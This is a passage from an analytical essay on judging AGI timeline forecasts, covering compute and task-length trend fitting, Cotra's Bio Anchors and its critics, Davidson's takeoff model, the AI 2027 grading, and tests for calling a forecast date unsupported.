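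New data may not settle which trend is right. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and the three trends would have put it at roughly 7, 8 or 9 hours. METR's 12-hour estimate is above the fastest trend, while the 7-hour estimate that excludes public tasks fits the slower ones.

Very short fitting periods can give absurd results. Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic's revenue grew so fast over five and a half months that at that rate it would exceed world GDP in early 2028. Growth that fast has to slow down, and a longer fitting period would at least have included some slower months.

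The forecaster also has to choose which quantity to extend. According to Epoch AI, computing power sold per quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and training computation grows fivefold. The record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Without better algorithms, a 2,000-fold gap would take 8.3 years to close at the growth rate for computing power sold, 4.7 years at the rate for training computation and 6.4 years at the rate for the largest data centre. Of the three, only training computation is the quantity in the crossing table.

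### Slowing and accelerating trends

The crossing formula assumes that growth stays constant. The next table keeps the tenfold rate for two years and then changes it.

| Requirement | Constant 10-fold | 10-fold, then 3-fold | 10-fold, then 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e28 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 1e30 | 3.3 years | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 1e34 | 7.3 years | 13.1 years | 4.7 years |

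Growth in training computation is likely to slow. It can't keep outpacing growth in chip sales. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. If the third is measured on a logarithmic scale, fivefold yearly growth would fall to 5^(2/3), or 2.9-fold, once runs stopped getting longer, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to finish, and that investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will probably check the returns on each step before paying for the next.

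*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* translates slower growth into dates. Its model has task length rise as a power of effective compute, while algorithms improve only as quickly as computation for experiments allows. This leads to a simple rule, with all growth measured on a logarithmic scale:

future growth in task length = (past growth in task length / past growth in computation) × future growth in computation

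If computation grows half as fast, the length of tasks AI systems can complete also grows half as fast. The researchers applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth in computation slows from about 2028. The date when AI systems can complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent success then moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent success, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait falls in the period of slow growth.

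The researchers tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It fitted well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training computation, but the gains levelled off somewhat at the top. If returns do diminish, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Other assumptions make the dates later than they might otherwise be. The model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without extra chips, and the 2029 date extends the trend from 2019 to 2025, which is slower than METR's recent fits. The estimated delays are therefore more useful than the calendar years.

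*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models accelerating progress on an index from 0, an automated coder, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, computation doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research. Better AI also speeds up research, by a factor of ten at the top of the index. The first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second about 3. A forecast made at the halfway point from the average pace so far would put the second half at about 15 months, five times as long as in the model. With the same starting pace but no speed-up from better AI, the whole index would take about 30 months instead of 18. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, so the model shows how large the effect would be if the assumption held, but it isn't evidence that progress will accelerate.

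We can't tell from past data which shape is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. All four fit about equally well, but the curve that levels off almost never reaches month-long tasks. A commenter objected that results going back to 2019 would favour steady or slightly accelerating growth, but the author refitted the curves to the longer series and found little change. The date therefore depends largely on the forecaster's prior belief about the shape.

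*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the fastest growth was already over. The paper aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of its own. Later results make an early plateau look unlikely. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. He also noted that these models had reached the top of METR's measuring range, so its tasks can no longer show clearly whether growth is slowing or speeding up.

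### The constructed claim with every correction

The next table applies the corrections to the constructed claim in turn, each row keeping the changes above it.

| Correction | Operations a second | Brains | Satellites running by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5e23 | 750 million | End of 2030 |
| Dense 8-bit speed of late-2025 chips | 1.9e23 | 190 million | End of 2030 |
| Only SpaceX's own research, at 35% utilisation | 2e22 | 20 million | End of 2030 |
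| 4 GW launched instead of 100 GW | 8e20 | 800,000 | During 2031 |
| 1e13 to 1e17 operations a second per brain | 8e20 | 8,000 to 80 million | During 2031 |
| Research 2.5 times as fast instead of ten | 8e20 | 8,000 to 80 million | During 2031 |

Faster launches and better chips would also raise the number of brains. If SpaceX launched all 100 GW on time with Rubin chips, its researchers would have about 7e22 operations a second, equivalent to 7 billion brains at the lowest estimate of the computation a brain needs. The corrected claim therefore gives a range of 8,000 to 7 billion brains.

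The count of brains varies by a factor of 10,000 with the estimate of the brain's speed, 25 with the launch schedule, and about 4 with the choice of chips. These inputs can't be ranked by how many years they move the AGI date, because the claim contains no formula for converting a number of brains into a date. The dates in the last column are for the satellites, not AGI, and change only with the launch schedule.

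Rewriting the claim in the crossing form would produce a date, but the satellites might not affect it. Both columns of the crossing table reach 1e28 FLOP before the end of 2028. If that were enough for AGI, developers could build it with computers on the ground two years before the deadline for the satellites.

### When to call a date unsupported

A reader can call a forecast date unsupported if at least one of these is true:

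- The forecaster gives no reason why the stated amount of computation would be enough for AGI.
- The date stays the same when the requirement changes a thousandfold, which means that it comes from a construction plan.
- Values from published sources move the date by more years than the forecaster allows for.
- The date depends on one fitting period or trend shape, and others fit the data about as well.

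The constructed claim fails on the first two counts. A forecast of AGI in 2029 based on the middle values above would fail on the third. Giving a range of years could fix that, but it would not supply a missing linking premise.

Sensitivity tests can also make a forecast look more reliable than it is. A third of the 27 combinations use a requirement of 1e28 only because the table has three rows, not because there is evidence that this value has a one in three chance of being right. Replacing 1e28 with 1e32 moves the middle result from 3.1 to 4.7 years. A simulation with 10,000 draws from the same invented range would look more scientific but be no better supported.

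Some uncertainties don't appear in the crossing formula. Wiblin lists several, including how many skills an AI needs before it can take over AI research and whether training on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, also improves performance on messier work. If developers still lack some essential method, AGI could come after every date in the range.

A wide range of dates does not favor the late end over the early end, and the 27 combinations include waits of about one year as well as waits of ten. Wiblin considers fully automated AI research plausible in 2028 but also sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

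## How earlier forecasts of this kind turned out

An old forecast can get the date wrong even though most of its inputs were right, or get the date right by luck, so a reader should score the inputs separately from the date. The reader can compare each value the forecaster assumed with the value measured later, then recalculate the date with the measured values. This works before anybody knows when AGI will arrive, because researchers can already measure how fast computation grew after the forecast.

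### Moravec and Kurzweil

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg pioneered AGI forecasts based on the brain's operations per second. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, each predicted the late 2020s. Moravec's first forecast was wrong. Kurzweil's could still prove right, in which case Moravec's second date would be more than ten years too late.

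The 2010 date failed because nobody had the software, so the premise linking hardware to AGI was wrong. The hardware was fast enough in time. Moravec's figure for the retina scales up to at most 1e15 calculations a second for a whole brain, and the fastest supercomputer passed that speed in 2008.

### How Bio Anchors reached the 2050s

Cotra's report estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that could transform the economy. Cotra used six biological comparisons, the "anchors" in the report's name, to estimate how much computation that training would require with the algorithms of 2020. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train.

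| Anchor | Where the requirement comes from | Median requirement (FLOP) | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation while growing up | 1e28 | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of seconds | 1e31 | 3 years |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from longer tasks | 3e34 | 2 years |
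| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of years | 1e38 | 2 years |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 2 years |

The three horizon anchors differ in how long the system must work before anyone can tell whether it did well. Training takes far more computation if that time is years instead of seconds. For the evolution anchor, Cotra counted only nematodes, a kind of tiny worm, because they are so numerous that other animals add little to the total. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts this anchor at 1e45 FLOP, but Cotra's median was about 1e41.

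Cotra divided 90 per cent of the weight among the six anchors and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all six were too low. This gave a probability for each possible compute requirement.

The growth rate came from estimates of how quickly developers would increase their spending, the price of computation would fall, and algorithms would improve. In her model, spending rises fast until the size of the economy limits it. The halving times in the table are her estimates for algorithms, and they equal yearly gains of only 1.2- to 1.4-fold. She also capped the total gain from algorithms, which for the medium-horizon anchor could cut the requirement by at most a factor of 1,000 by 2100.

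In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, which Alexander gives as 2053. According to Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra also put the chance of transformative AI by 2031 at 10 per cent.

### Scoring the growth rates

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Bio Anchors with a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Scott Alexander explains in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, that AI in this model takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He gives the new median date for AGI as 2043, while *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

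Two years later John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's report as well. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They had assumed that algorithms would improve 1.3-fold a year, and the measured rate was threefold. These figures imply that they expected physical computation to grow about 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3), while the measured growth was 3.6-fold. The retrospective therefore uses 3.6 for both the expected growth in effective compute and the measured growth in physical computation.

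On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that error. Crox's own figures for Davidson's model split the error more evenly between algorithms and physical computation. They put overall growth at about 2.5-fold a year in the model and about 12-fold as measured. The model assumed that physical computation would grow roughly twofold a year, while Epoch AI measured four- to fivefold growth. Alexander's praise for the spending and price forecasts therefore fits Cotra's work better than Davidson's.

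Cotra took her rate for algorithms mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found a 1.7-fold yearly gain. The study already understated progress because its target was easy. Cotra then assumed even slower progress, partly because researchers can practise on a fixed benchmark but not on a transformative system that nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. The threefold rate is also only one of several estimates.

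The crossing formula shows how much this one input matters. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about twelve factors of ten. The next table shows how long it would take to cover that distance at constant growth.

| Rates used | Yearly growth | Years for twelve factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, as Alexander reports them | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| The same, with Hernandez and Brown's rate for algorithms | 4.7-fold | 18.0 |
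| The same, with algorithms improving threefold | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| All measured rates | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Correcting algorithms alone brings the crossing forward by 8.5 years, and correcting everything else brings it forward by only another 1.4. Counting from 2020, the first row gives about 2042, well before Cotra's median of 2053, because her growth rates fall over time. Her median corresponds to average growth of only 2.3-fold a year. At the measured rate of threefold a year, algorithms also improve 1,000-fold in a little over six years, so by 2026 they would have made all the progress that Cotra allowed before 2100 under the medium-horizon anchor.

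### Where the 2030 date comes from

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox replaces its numbers with Epoch AI's. But besides raising the growth rates, Crox lowered the compute requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
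| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox gives 2030 as his overall average after considering several scenarios. His aggressive scenario reaches full automation by the end of 2026 and his conservative one in the mid-2030s.

The growth rates come from data, but the lower requirement depends on Crox's judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of the work in AI research (range 1 to 10 per cent). Davidson's model assumes that going from 1 per cent to 100 per cent takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, so Crox could use his estimate to work out how much more effective compute full automation would need. He acknowledged that the 2.5 per cent was hard to ground in evidence. If the true figure were 0.25 per cent, the date would change substantially. The 2030 date therefore comes from a partly corrected model, and nobody has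 confirmed it.

### The critics of Bio Anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, rejected the whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to find a new approach that no trend in computation would predict. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened. In about 2024, developers began to let models work for longer on each answer, which he considers the one important change since 2020, but not a new paradigm. Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s either way, because if existing methods would take that long, somebody would find better ones first. Alexander calls this reasoning "basically on the mark".

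Yudkowsky also objected on historical grounds. In Alexander's paraphrase, reposted as *Bio Anchors*, he predicts that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away. The forecasts described here show something like this pattern. Moravec's dates were 22 and 41 years ahead when he made them, Kurzweil's was a little under 30, and Cotra's was just over 30. In the same dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy replies that Cotra's method would also have pointed to about 2050 if used in earlier years. If so, the method doesn't keep moving the date back, but the date could still be wrong.

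*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends Cotra's report, objecting that most of Yudkowsky's critique concerns assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, acknowledged most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him, but valued the method for setting bounds on the date. But those bounds also depend on how fast training compute grows. Starting from GPT-3's 1e23 FLOP, developers would reach the evolution anchor in about 32 years if compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and in 17 or 18 years if it grew 10.7-fold.

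Alexander thinks the disputed anchors made little difference because the high and low ones cancel out. If Cotra had used only a brain-sized network that learns from tasks of hours to days, her date would barely have changed. This supports the average but doesn't justify the choice of anchors. The short and long horizons differ by a factor of ten million, which takes 12.6 years to cover at 3.6-fold annual growth and 6.8 years at 10.7-fold.

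The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the detail in Bio Anchors hid its dependence on a single assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law. Alexander disagrees, since every forecast has background assumptions and this one has held well enough so far. But he credits Nostalgebraist for complaining in passing that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things" and had based her forecast for algorithms, the input that turned out to matter most, on one paper about image recognition.

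Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve, when both should have been ranges that change over time. He also expected faster algorithmic progress, and his modified version gave a median of 2036. Alexander agrees that ranges could have shown how much these inputs matter, but points out that Hobbhahn had two more years of data. Cotra let readers change the inputs, but they could have discovered how much these ones matter only by trying rates well above those she suggested.

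A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure had perhaps largely settled the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other input if her rate for algorithms had been higher. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because only one suitable study existed, and that even rounding its rate up would have left the date much too late. The table above partly supports his second point, since Hernandez and Brown's own rate brings the crossing forward by less than four years. But Cotra evidently had other ways to get an earlier date. The commenter pointed out that when she shortened her timelines in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate for algorithms.

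Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, remembers going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to the value he believed, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that produces 2030 as easily as 2050, and suspected that people have an intuition about the date before they choose the inputs. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both can be partly right. The spreadsheet doesn't determine a date, but people who use it have to say which input they disagree about, and measurements have since settled part of that disagreement.

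### Newer forecasts with results

AI 2027 included many predictions for 2025, and in early 2026 its forecasters graded them. They compared each measure's actual pace with the pace in the scenario, so a measure that took 18 months to make 12 months' predicted progress would score 67 per cent. When they averaged the scores by category, progress ran at 58 to 66 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of those 15 predictions were about computation, and the forecasters didn't want one topic to have so much weight.

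The scenario was published in April 2025 and had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress runs at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the 21 months before 2027 become about 32, so the move from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would start in the summer of 2027 and end in late 2028. The forecasters' own adjusted estimate is mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expect computation and the research workforce to grow more slowly.

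Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier since then. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks the median dates for a superhuman coder, an AI that is better and much faster at coding than the best engineer at a leading AI company. By January 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his date to late 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland had moved his to early 2032. In April, both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, after METR's measure of task length began doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed the most cautious forecast, moved its date from 2032 to 2031. Anyone who cites one of these dates should also give the month the forecaster chose it.

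Forecasts for a single year are easier to score. The newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI published an analysis of the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
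| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They volunteered for the survey, and half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, so they don't represent experts in general. According to the analysis, biology experts and successful forecasters in another study drastically underestimated how much AI would help non-experts with dangerous biological work.

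The revenue forecast shows why the starting value should be scored separately. The median forecast implies 3.4-fold growth from the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion, but part of that figure was months old, and the companies' revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion. The outdated baseline therefore explains a little under half of the error, and the rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold instead of 3.4-fold.

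Accurate forecasts over one year are weak evidence about who has the right date for AGI. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Cotra finished third out of 421 forecasters, five years after publishing a median forecast in the 2050s.

### Scoring without an agreed AGI date

Alexander judges Bio Anchors to be about twenty years too late by comparing its date with today's forecasts, which may also be wrong. The error in the growth rate is better established because the assumed rate can be compared with measurements. Alexander also helped prepare AI 2027, so he has some stake in early dates, but anyone can check the growth figures.

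Researchers may never agree on when AGI arrived. One commenter on Alexander's retrospective argued that people 10 or 20 years ago would have called today's language models AGI, since a single program can write poetry, describe images and write code. By that standard, Kurzweil's date was slightly too late. Another commenter thought no system will ever be "as smart as humans", because AI is already far better at some tasks and far worse at others, which would make Kurzweil's date impossible to score.

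It is still possible to reject some of the requirements. Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP to train in 2025. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, that was equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP with the 2020 algorithms Cotra assumes, or twelve times the 1e28 median for her lifetime anchor. That median was therefore too low, unless Grok 4 or one of its competitors counts as transformative. At the measured growth rate, developers will reach the short-horizon anchor's requirement of 1e31 FLOP in 2027 or 2028. If the resulting models are not transformative, that would count against the short-horizon anchor but not against the higher ones.

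Moravec's date of 2010 was too early and Cotra's median looks too late, so the record doesn't show which way to correct a new date. It also contains only a handful of forecasts, and they aren't independent, since Davidson built on Cotra and Crox built on Davidson.

Scoring each part of the constructed claim separately would keep a lucky date from counting as a successful forecast. If a laboratory on the ground built AGI in 2030 while SpaceX had 4 GW in orbit, the date would be right, but the satellites would have had nothing to do with it. If all 100 GW were running on time and AGI didn't exist, the launch forecast would have succeeded, but the premise linking that capacity to AGI would have failed. Before 2030, readers can score the number of launches each year, the power per tonne of the first satellites and the measured speed-up in research.
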